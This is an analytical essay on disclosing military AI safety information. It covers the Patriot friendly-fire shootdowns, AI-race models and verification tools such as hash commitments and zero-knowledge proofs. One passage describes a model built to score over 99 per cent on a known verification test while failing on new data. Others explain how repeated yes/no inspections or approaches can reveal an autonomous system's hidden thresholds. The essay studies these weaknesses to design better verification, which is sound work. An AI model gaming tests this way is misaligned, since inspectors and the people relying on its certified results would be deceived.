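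## How disclosure can reduce accidents

The argument against disclosure assumes that opponents would do more damage with the information than accidents would do without it. To make that comparison, one needs some idea of how a disclosure prevents an accident. There are four main routes, and they depend on different people learning different things:

| Who learns | What they can then do | What they need to know | Use of the same facts to an attacker |
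|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | Find faults the owner missed | Test data, the model, or footage of the system at work | High for the model and data |
| Other militaries | Avoid repeating a failure | What caused it and what cured it | Low once the owner has repaired the fault |
| Rivals | Avoid setting the system off | What the system treats as a threat | Low for a general rule, high for an exact threshold |
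| Operators and allies | Stop trusting the system where it fails | Failure rates for each condition | High if the figures leak |

Operators and allies need almost the same information as an attacker, but the owner can give it to operators and allies in confidence, whereas outside researchers usually depend on publication. The overlap with what an attacker needs is smallest for a military that wants to avoid repeating someone else's accident. It needs to know what went wrong, and the owner can explain that after repairing the fault.

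### Faults that outsiders find

Patriot, an American air-defence system, attracted unusual public scrutiny after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the US Army first claimed that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Iraqi Scud missiles. Over the following year, the Army lowered its estimate to 79 per cent over Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent over Israel. Slate also reports that Congress's auditors later put the rate at 9 per cent, and the Israeli military put it at 2 per cent. The estimates differ partly because each side accepted different evidence as proof of a hit, but the Army's first claim was clearly far too high.

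*Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the dispute in which two MIT scientists, relying heavily on television footage of the interceptions, challenged the Army's studies of the Patriot missile. Outsiders can therefore correct an owner who has released very little, at least when the weapon works in front of cameras. They can't film an image-recognition model working inside a surveillance drone, so they would need its test pictures or the model itself, which an attacker would also want.

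The debate was also about whether Patriot worked, not whether it was safe to fly near. Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged eight of nine engagements successful and the ninth a probable success. The earlier criticism may have helped, but the Army also had a new interceptor by then, and the Iraqi missiles were slow and didn't break up in flight as the Scuds had. Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft in the same war.

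### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. A second shootdown killed the pilot of an American fighter, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

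Patriot's software used programmed criteria and had not learned from examples. The shootdowns are still a useful comparison for military AI because a machine mislabeled the aircraft and people had little time or information to question the label.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found no single cause. Several of the failures it lists were gaps in what one group knew about someone else's equipment, or about its own:

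- The Tornado's crew didn't know that their identification system, which answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly, had failed. Some power failures may not have triggered a warning in the cockpit.
- The Patriot crew had no codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they also lacked a wider picture of the aircraft around them.
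- The people who wrote the return procedures had not taken account of where the batteries were and where their missiles could reach.
- The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The descending Tornado met them.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not covered false alarms. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

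The American task force reached similar conclusions. It observed that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but the 30 days of war included only nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition sorties. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 1,000, it would have raised 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 82 per cent of its alarms would have been false. A crew who had read only that the software was 99.9 per cent accurate would not have known that most of its alarms were false.

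Telling crews that most alarms are false may make them hesitate over a real missile, and an enemy who learns of their hesitation has a better chance of hitting them. The task force still wanted operators to have more control over the system. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which reduce the danger to them without making crews slower to fire elsewhere.

Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to repairing the identification system. The system had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had fixed the fault properly. People in the armed forces had already seen the fault, so an internal report would have told them little. Publicity might have given someone a stronger reason to pay for a repair, but that is a guess.

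After the Tornado accident, the British and American governments shared much more with each other than with the public. The British investigators used the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from witnesses of both nationalities. They thanked the US Army for its help and recommended giving the American investigators their full report. The public received short summaries. A junior British defence minister placed the British one in the parliamentary library on 14 May 2004 (Caplin, 2004). The American one appeared in January 2005, while the full report stayed classified.

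The summary describes the recommendations as already "being implemented", so publication can't have started the British repairs. The recommendations included a cockpit warning for every kind of failure in the identification system and a check of the system after each take-off. Neither summary shows whether publicity sped up American repairs. Publicity did let outsiders study the accident. McCarthy, for example, re-examined it in an MIT thesis that drew on the British findings, although much more work would be needed to turn such an analysis into a change to the weapon.

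The summaries could have helped an opponent by revealing that crews fired on certain tracks that gave no identification, and that a battery could be cut off from its headquarters. But they left out the numerical criteria that a track had to meet. The Iraqi forces that Patriot had faced no longer existed by then, and nobody appears to have shown that any other opponent used the summaries. This is modest evidence that a state can publish the causes of an accident fairly safely, but not that publication prevented another accident.

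Accidents like these are so rare that the benefit is hard to measure. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. If a reform halved that rate, another war of the same size would bring one shootdown on average instead of two, and the chance of having none would rise from 14 to 37 per cent. Even a war without a shootdown would therefore be weak evidence that the reform had worked.

There is even less public evidence about military AI. GAO's 2026 warning about undocumented shortfalls concerns possible future accidents. No government appears to have published an inquiry into an accident with a machine-learning weapon that is as detailed as the British one, so it is hard to say how often secrecy has kept known faults from the people who use such weapons.

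### Sharing nuclear safety with rivals

The United States has sometimes helped other nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, make their weapons safer. In the early 1960s it began fitting its weapons with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from arming a weapon. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would probably have been aimed at the United States. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a speech at the University of Michigan. He explained their purpose, but the details of how they worked stayed secret.

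*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argues that the success of safety assistance to a rival depends partly on how complex the technology is. A rival can build its own version of a simple idea after hearing it described, but a complex device requires tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers gain by doing the work and can't fully write down. To pass on that knowledge, scientists from the two countries have to work together for a long time, which requires them to trust each other.

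Close cooperation also increases the risk of giving away secrets. In more advanced weapons, the lock is deep inside the warhead so that a thief can't bypass it without wrecking the weapon. An engineer explaining exactly how to install such a lock would have to reveal a good deal about American warheads, and the recipient would have to describe its own.

The United States therefore helped more readily with things outside the warhead. In the 1990s it gave Russia protective containers, armoured blankets and safer railway wagons for moving nuclear weapons, and scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories visited each other. Similar exchanges with China ended after a congressional committee alleged in 1999 that China had stolen American weapon secrets. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million on helping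 Pakistan guard its weapons, but had concluded that the law didn't allow it to share the locks. Pakistani officials feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling Pakistan's weapons.

It is hard to tell how many accidents any of this prevented. No country has ever had an accidental nuclear detonation, whether or not it received American help. The Soviet leadership also had its own reasons for wanting tight control over its weapons, so it might have adopted locks even without the American speech.

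Ding's distinction suggests that some machine-learning safety advice would be easy to share and use. One sentence is enough to explain to an engineer that each picture should be run through a model at several sizes. Learning to run good trials is much harder, because testers have to judge which conditions to try and when a strange result is a warning. A rival's testers might need to learn this by watching the owner's testers at work, and they would then see how the owner looks for weaknesses and what it tends to miss.

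A state may also use a weapon sooner if it is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a risky technology, finds that states may respond to better safety by taking more risks, which can cancel or even reverse the gain. *The IAEA Solution* suggests limiting this danger through a pact in which the leading state shares other technical discoveries and the lagging state gives up a risky technology in return. The lagging state then has something to lose if it deploys the technology anyway.

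### Rules of behaviour at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement let rivals avoid accidents without learning how each other's equipment worked. During the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, aimed weapons at each other and sometimes collided. The two governments signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972 to set rules for these encounters. Ships watching the other side must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. The two navies also agreed to use common signals, give notice of dangerous exercises, exchange information about collisions and meet every year.

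None of this required technical disclosure. A Soviet captain could understand that an American ship should not aim its guns at his without knowing the range of its radar or the accuracy of those guns. Even the rule on distance specifies no fixed number, so neither navy could treat a particular distance as safe and sail right up to it.

Officers on both sides thought that dangerous encounters became less common and that the annual meetings helped. But the fall in incidents can't all be credited to the rules, because relations between the two countries were improving anyway. They signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arms the day after the naval agreement. Rules and better information also can't prevent a collision that one side wants. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own.

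Suppose both navies now operate unmanned patrol boats that decide by themselves when something is approaching dangerously. A promise that the boats won't aim weapons at passing ships would help rival crews and reveal almost nothing, and the rival navy could see whether the owner kept it. If the owner announced that a boat treats anything within 500 metres as an attacker, rival crews would know exactly where to stop. But an opponent could use the same information to wait at 510 metres, or send a fishing boat to 490 to provoke a reaction.

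The owner could announce a wider safety distance than the one programmed into the boat. If it asked ships to stay 2,000 metres away, careful crews would be safe and an opponent would still not know the real threshold. But the opponent could look for it by approaching repeatedly, and software would probably react more consistently than a human captain, making the threshold easier to find. The vague wording that worked in 1972 relied on captains' judgement, whereas a programmer has to turn "far enough away" into something a computer can apply.

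### Does knowing a rival's progress make states careless?

Disclosures about safety often reveal how capable a system is. A rival that learns of a high average detection rate, for example, also learns how far the owner's programme has advanced. Researchers have used several mathematical models to study whether such knowledge makes competitors take fewer safety precautions.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it succeeds, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. After a disaster, every team gets 0. At e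 = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower stops trying to undercut the leader when these are equal:

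s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

With enmity e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster 80 per cent of the time. The leader chooses a higher safety level when its lead is bigger or enmity is lower.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can then be careful, and only weak ones gamble. A disaster becomes likely only if both teams are weak, because otherwise the stronger and more careful one wins. If teams know each other's capabilities, strong teams gamble too when their capabilities are close.

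For two teams, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity e | Range of capability μ | Neither knows any capability (per cent) | Each knows its own (per cent) | Each knows both (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |

The effect of disclosure is the difference between the last two columns. At e = 0.5, disclosure reduces the danger if μ is below about 1.67 and increases it above that. A low μ means that cutting corners can help a team more than skill does. At e = 1, disclosure never helps. The conclusion that information increases risk is therefore too simple for a state that already knows how good its own system is and is deciding whether to disclose it.

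The seemingly reassuring column for complete ignorance is a poor argument against testing, because in the model any team can choose its level of safety, even if it knows nothing about its own system. In practice, a military can't make its recogniser safe without knowing where it fails.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model and apply it to two states developing a military technology. If their performance, meaning capability minus safety, is k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

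e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

In this formula, e is the constant 2.718 and no longer means enmity. The number m measures decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 50.

Two states that discover they are level have a strong reason to cut safety if small leads decide the race, but little to gain from it if luck matters more. In that case, a state that discovers it is far behind may also race less hard, and this benefit outweighs the danger from close races. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with strong enmity, public knowledge is safer until m, which measures how much small leads matter, reaches about 6. Above that, private knowledge is safer, though the advantage can be tiny. With the same values and an unlimited m, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues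 put the risk at about 49 per cent whether knowledge is public or private.

The basic version counts only the winner's safety, but with military AI both sides may field a system, and either system can cause an accident. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's precautions. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because it gets only part of the benefit. If both sides' precautions count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nobody's capability choose 55 per cent of the safety they would choose in the basic version, provided that neither level is at its maximum.

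The historical evidence is mixed. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built its own. By 1961, when it learned that the estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race made worse by private information, and suggest that a real demonstration of Soviet strength might have prevented it. But the Soviets had no lead to demonstrate. Honest figures might have calmed the Americans by showing how far behind the Soviets were, which the Soviets wanted to hide.

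The launch of the Sputnik satellite in the same year had the opposite effect, because it was a public display by a close competitor. The United States hurried its delayed satellite programme and launched its first satellite four months later. That fits the model's account of close races, although a failed satellite launch would not have been a disaster for everyone. These cases illustrate the model but can't test it, because nobody measured decisiveness or enmity independently.

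Both models also have competitors choose their level of safety only once. States that face each other for years can reward restraint and respond to a rival that abandons it, which makes information more valuable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change their speed of development at any time, and suggests that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

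In the simplest case, where the risk λ is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, both firms do at least as well by keeping to the safe pace as by racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2 a year, both firms do better at the safe pace once the risk of disaster reaches about 10 per cent a year. Even then, each firm may be tempted to get ahead while the other holds back.

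Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a system. If one firm secretly races while the other keeps to the safe pace, and its progress stays hidden for a time ℓ, it builds up a lead of

(1 − g) × ℓ

before the other can respond. With g at 0.5, a delay of six months gives it a lead worth three months of work at full speed, while a delay of two months gives it only one. A military that reveals a new recogniser only when it enters service makes this delay as long as possible. It could shorten the delay by announcing the start of trials, which would require it to publish a date and no test results.

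## Ways to disclose safety information without exposing weaknesses

A state that wants to prevent accidents can usually release part of what it knows, wait to publish until a fault is gone, or inform a single recipient, rather than publish everything or nothing. Whichever option it chooses, the information it releases must not help an opponent choose an attack or the conditions in which to move.

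| Option | Released | Withheld | Could an opponent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | How the owner plans and runs trials | Results | Rarely, unless the methods show which conditions nobody tried |
| Average or minimum score | One or two figures for the whole system | Results for each condition | Hardly, if even the worst condition is good |
| Release after repair | What failed and what cured it | The fault, until the repair | Only against copies that nobody has updated |
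| Confidential exchange | Failure rates or doctrine, to one government | Everything, from the public | Yes, if it leaks or the recipient turns hostile |
| Supervised inspection | Answers to agreed questions | Weights, code and data | Yes, if the inspector can ask enough questions |
| Stripped incident report | Place, date, equipment, kind of error | Cause and technical detail | Sometimes, because place and date give away the weather |

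### Methods, minimum scores and repaired faults

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) suggests that states publish how they test military AI without revealing what particular systems can do. The United States takes a similar approach to legal reviews, in which lawyers check whether armed forces could use a new weapon lawfully. It encourages other countries to hold strict reviews but doesn't share its own reviews of specific weapons.

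A general description of test methods is safe to release, such as that testers vary the weather and film from several heights. A complete list of trial conditions is riskier. If it includes rain, snow and fog but not dust, an opponent has a reason to try dust. The owner can instead explain how testers choose the conditions, for instance that they draw days at random from local weather records.

CNAS worries more that rivals who learn to test well will field better weapons. A state has to judge whether a rival's AI is more dangerous to it when reliable or unreliable. The answer probably depends on the system. A rival's unreliable air-defence battery might shoot down one of the state's airliners in peacetime, while an unreliable missile seeker may miss its target.

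Methods don't help a convoy commander who needs to know what happens in dust. An average is little better, since it can hide one very bad condition. A minimum score is more useful. Suppose an owner publishes that its detector finds 92 per cent of vehicles on average and at least 88 per cent in each of 12 kinds of weather. The most that an opponent can gain by choosing the weather is

A − f

where A is the average and f is the minimum. That is 4 percentage points here, compared with 49.5 for the detector that found only 40 per cent of vehicles in dust. An ally who plans on 88 per cent is safe in all 12 conditions, provided that the trials were large enough. Even a detector that missed nothing would need 24 runs in each condition before its owner could be 95 per cent sure that it finds 88 per cent of vehicles there.

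Publishing a minimum suits good systems best. If the owner of the detector that fails in dust published a minimum of 40 per cent, it would tell opponents that some condition is worth looking for. If it stays silent while other owners publish, readers will suspect a low figure anyway. Owners therefore have the most reason to withhold the minimum for the systems that people most need to be warned about.

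The owner of a military AI system can wait until it has repaired a fault and then publish the fault and the fix. An opponent can then use the information only against copies with the old software. If technicians have updated 360 of 400 drones, and the opponent can't tell them apart, an attack that exploits the fault will work on one drone in ten. Missiles in sealed canisters and drones sold abroad may keep the old software for years, so the owner has to count those as unrepaired. The owner also needs a deadline for publishing, because otherwise it will never disclose the faults it can't repair.

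Governments have agreed to something similar for ordinary software. According to Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted 16 voluntary cyber security measures between 2013 and 2016, including reporting vulnerabilities.

### Telling another government or letting it look

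CNAS argues that in private talks between armed forces, officers can address one audience, ask each other questions and worry less about looking strong in public. For military AI, private talks also let the owner give each recipient only the information it needs. The owner can give an ally whose trucks confuse the detector the failure rates for those trucks, and tell a rival what distance its ships should keep. A leak from either would then expose only what that recipient was told, not the whole table.

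A rival may want to check such statements for itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recommends that states first agree which components inspectors may see, such as the weights, code, training data or logs. Under the most cautious arrangement, inspectors would see none of these. They would bring test pictures, the owner would run the model on them in a closed room, and the inspectors would receive only a yes-or-no result.

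Yes-or-no answers can still expose a weakness when an inspector combines them. Suppose an unmanned patrol boat reacts when an approaching ship comes within a set distance, which is a whole number of metres from 1 to 1,024. An inspector can find the exact distance in ten questions by asking whether it is 512 metres or less, then halving the remaining range with each new question. An inspector who asks about ten kinds of weather learns which of them the detector can't handle. The owner therefore has to limit the number of questions and have a say in choosing them.

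In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the American defence website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) asks for "filterability", meaning that monitors can separate the answer they need from everything else they might learn, and that the inspected state can check what they collected, kept and passed on. He also proposes measuring how much information leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other sources. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

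### Incident reports without the cause

The Vienna Document 2011 commits OSCE states to exchange information about their armed forces. If a hazardous military incident occurs, the state whose forces were involved should inform the others, and any affected state can ask for an explanation. Miotto, who works at the OSCE, proposes applying this procedure to military AI and adding a shared record of incidents. Each entry would give the location, the type of equipment and what happened, such as a misidentified target or a drone that crossed a border.

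Even a harmless-looking entry like this can reveal a weakness, because anyone who knows the place and date can look up the weather. One misidentification in snow is weak evidence that snow causes errors. But in a region where it snows on one day in ten, the probability that at least six of eight reported errors would happen in snow by chance is about 1 in 43,000. An opponent who saw that pattern would know to move when it snows.

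When a military drone crosses a border, its owner can limit the public report to the month and province. The state whose border it crossed loses little, because it already knows the exact time and place. Allied safety officers may need to know the weather, which can't be worked out from the month and province, so they should get the full incident record in confidence.

A record that depends on voluntary reports may also be incomplete. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes this problem with the forms that states submit under the Biological Weapons Convention. Many states submit no forms. Others make mistakes because officials are short of time or agencies fail to coordinate, and these mistakes can damage the trust that the forms are meant to build. A blank record of military AI accidents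 could mean that a state had none, didn't notice them or didn't report them.

### Fixing a record with a hash

Cryptography lets an owner prove something later without revealing it now. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing a single character in the file produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. The owner of a model or an accident log can use it as follows:

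1. It adds a long random number to the file.
2. It runs both through the hash function and publishes the resulting string, called a commitment.
3. It keeps the file and the random number secret.
4. After an accident, it shows both to the investigators, who repeat the calculation and compare the strings.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) names the two properties that a commitment needs. It must be binding, so that the owner can't later produce a different file that matches the string, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the file from the string. The random number keeps the file hidden. A log that records only whether a system passed or failed each of 20 trials has about a million possible versions, so without the random number an opponent could hash them all and see which one matches.

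A commitment gives an opponent no information that would help it choose an attack or a condition to exploit. It stops the owner from rewriting a log after something has gone wrong, which makes the owner's later disclosures easier to believe. By itself it doesn't prevent accidents, and it can't stop the owner from writing a false log in the first place.

An owner can also reveal one log entry and keep the rest secret by using a Merkle tree. The owner hashes each entry with a separate random number, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string remains. To show that an entry belongs to a log of 1,024, the owner reveals that entry, its random number and ten of the intermediate strings. If a drone strays over a border, the owner could show the neighbouring country the record of that flight without revealing anything about the other 1,023 entries.

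The timing of commitments can still reveal information. If the owner commits to new weights two weeks after an accident in snow, an opponent may conclude that the old ones worked poorly in snow. Daley similarly worries that a series of reports on how AI laboratories use their chips might reveal their pace of work. The owner can avoid revealing when the weights change by publishing a new commitment every month, whether or not the model has changed. Each commitment uses a new random number, so the string looks different even when the weights are the same.

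### Proving that a model passed a test

With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives the example of a citizen who proves that their income is below $30,000, and so qualifies for a benefit, without disclosing the income. In general, the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which

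C(x, w) = true

Here x is public and C is a calculation that both sides have agreed on. For a vehicle recogniser, x would contain the commitment to the model, the test pictures with their labels, and the pass mark. The secret w would be the weights and the random number used to make the commitment. C would check that the weights match the commitment, run the model on the pictures and compare its score with the pass mark.

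The inspector can check this without repeating the calculation. The prover encodes all the intermediate results as a polynomial and commits to it, and the inspector then asks for its value at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the prover has changed one number, the chance of missing the change is at most d divided by the number of points the inspector can choose from. For a cubic and 2.1 billion points, that is about 1 in 700 million. Real systems combine many such checks. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover also mixes in random numbers, so the values it reveals contain no information about the weights.

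The two sides must do things in the right order:

1. The owner commits to the model.
2. The inspector chooses test pictures that the owner has never seen.
3. The owner runs the model and sends the proof.
4. The inspector checks the proof.

Luck and colleagues show that an owner who sees the test pictures before committing to a model can cheat. They built a model that scored over 99 per cent on the known test and under 30 per cent on new examples from the same source. Six of the nine published schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to this kind of cheating. The proofs were sound, but the results they proved were a poor guide to how the model would behave in use.

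This condition would be hard to meet for a military recogniser. Fresh pictures of military vehicles are scarce, and the inspector can't safely reuse a set because the owner may have learned from it. The MSTAR radar images would be useless as a test because they have been public for three decades. A rival that supplied its own pictures would also give the owner labelled examples for its next round of training.

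The proof also reveals the statement it proves. An owner can safely prove that its model found at least 88 per cent of vehicles in each of 12 conditions. But if the inspector may choose any set of pictures, it can ask for a proof on snow alone, and it would learn almost as much from a refusal as from a failure.

### What proofs cost in 2026

Most recent measurements concern language models, which are usually far larger than vehicle recognisers. In *Jolt Atlas* (2026), a laptop took 14 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 250,000 parameters, while the published time for an earlier tool was 237 seconds. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), one graphics processor took 92.5 seconds to prove that a model with 32 billion parameters had correctly processed 4,096 tokens, or word fragments. The proof cost about 6 cents to produce, and another computer could check it in 19 seconds.

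Solberg's system isn't zero-knowledge, however. He estimates that a private model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and he intends the system for models whose weights are already public. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve does hide the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active for each token. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of the answer.

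Other results are less complete. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reaches 70 billion parameters by proving only a sample of the model's layers, and that result comes from a single run. An inspector who checked eight of 80 layers at random would catch a cheat that altered one layer only 10 per cent of the time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs about a model's training and lets an owner commit to the released weights once and reuse that commitment in later audits. But its times for models of up to 13 billion parameters are sums of the times for separate operations, measured on synthetic numbers.

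The computing time looks manageable for a recogniser. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself. If the same ratio held for image models, which is a guess, a five-minute trial would take about four hours to prove.

### From the proof to the weapon

An ally wants to know about a drone, but a proof covers only a calculation, which may not be the one the drone runs. Solberg's method needs whole-number arithmetic, so he first converts the model, and the converted version picks the same next token as the original only 86.3 per cent of the time. An owner who proved something about a converted recogniser would have to fly that version for the proof to apply.

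The proof would also have to cover the rest of the system, because the recogniser is only one part of it. If the owner changes the alert threshold, the preprocessing or the rule for combining sensors, the drone behaves differently even though the recogniser's weights still match the commitment.

Luck and colleagues propose that civilian providers send a new proof with every answer, so that customers know the certified model produced it. A drone that did this would need much more computing power and a radio link, which an enemy could jam or trace. Even then, the proof would show only that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular picture, not that the picture came from the drone's camera or that the drone acted on the answer.

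Inspectors could instead visit a depot, pick drones at random and compare the hash of each one's software with the commitment. If 10 of 100 drones carried a different model and the inspectors checked 20, they would find at least one of the ten about 90 per cent of the time. But they would need a device that both sides trust to read the memory without keeping a copy. Technicians can also install new software within hours, so the check is valid only for the day of the inspection.

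A special chip in the weapon could report which software is running. Solberg notes that this requires trusting the hardware, and a rival has little reason to trust a chip supplied by the weapon's owner. Cryptography therefore works best between parties who already cooperate. An ally who believes that the weapon runs the software its owner claims can use a cryptographic proof to confirm the test result without seeing the weights.

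### What the main proposals ask states to reveal

None of the four best-known proposals for exchanging information on military AI depends on cryptography, and none asks states to publish a system's failure rates:

| Proposal | What states would reveal | Security cost it names |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2021 | Test processes; how autonomous vehicles behave; which vehicles are autonomous; deployments in disputed areas | Rivals may field more effective systems |
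| Puscas, for UNIDIR, 2024 | Good test practice and lessons learned; how legal reviews work; doctrine | Says that states should protect sensitive information in legal reviews |
| Model practices, 2024 | Parts of their approach to testing; lessons from use | None in the published summary |
| Miotto, 2025 | Plans, budgets and research; new equipment with AI; basic facts about incidents | Publishing a model's limits could reveal gaps in military effectiveness |

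CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) lists the 22 model practices, which come from unofficial talks between American, Chinese, Indian and European experts. One is for states to release "aspects of their processes and approaches", which a government could do by publishing a page of general statements. Another is for testers to plan how they will communicate results to "all relevant stakeholders". If those stakeholders include allied troops, this practice comes closer than anything else in the four proposals to warning the people at risk.

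Miotto expects states to refuse to publish system cards, documents that describe an AI model's abilities and limits, so he concentrates on equipment and intentions. If a state sends a self-navigating drone to watch its border, he argues, the neighbour may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. He also suggests demonstrations, which the Vienna Document already requires for new types of major weapons. A state could show an armoured vehicle navigating by itself without sharing the software or the training data. Since the state would pick the route and the day, observers would learn little about how to stop the vehicle or when to keep clear of it.

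Some of CNAS's 2021 suggestions could help an opponent. CNAS proposes marking autonomous vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals, and worries mainly that states might send false signals or misread true ones. But an opponent could also use the markings to identify which vehicles are worth trying to trick with methods that work against software. Similarly, an agreement to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas would show an opponent where it can move without meeting them. A promise such as "our ship will fire back if you fire at it" is safer because it doesn't reveal a threshold.

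Governments seem to prefer measures that say little about any particular system. In May 2024 UNIDIR asked delegates from a range of countries to score possible measures from 1 to 4:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good test practice and lessons learned | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
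| Publish how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Set up a UN expert group on such measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Puscas warns that the scores show only the participants' views, and the differences are small. Still, the delegates rated publishing test practice as more acceptable than effective, and gave confidential talks the highest impact score in this table. UNIDIR didn't ask what they thought of releasing test results.

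### The 2026 argument over verification

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, think a lack of verification tools is a large part of the problem. Earlier treaties relied on physical measurements that any trained expert could repeat, such as the neutron readings that identified banned Soviet missiles. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI, because methods for interpreting neural networks don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. They want AI researchers and arms-control specialists to develop the tools together.

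One of their ideas is to monitor the computing power that states use for military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in general ones, and they propose research to test this. This seems doubtful for recognisers, since Wang and colleagues needed only 780 pictures to adapt a public car detector to a new street. A limit on computing power would hardly affect work on that scale.

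Daley doubts that better tools would be enough. His example is an agreement under which the United States and China declare their largest AI training runs, but he builds on Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, which also applies to weapons. In his account, a state that fears spying restricts what monitors see. This leaves doubt about whether the state is complying, which domestic opponents of the deal use to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying. Better software for analysing the data makes cheating easier to detect, but it also lets monitors infer more from the same records, including records that seemed harmless when collected.

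Daley argues that science alone can't determine how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. Daley writes that, similarly, a zero-knowledge protocol can limit what its own messages reveal but can't be used to determine what risk a government should take.

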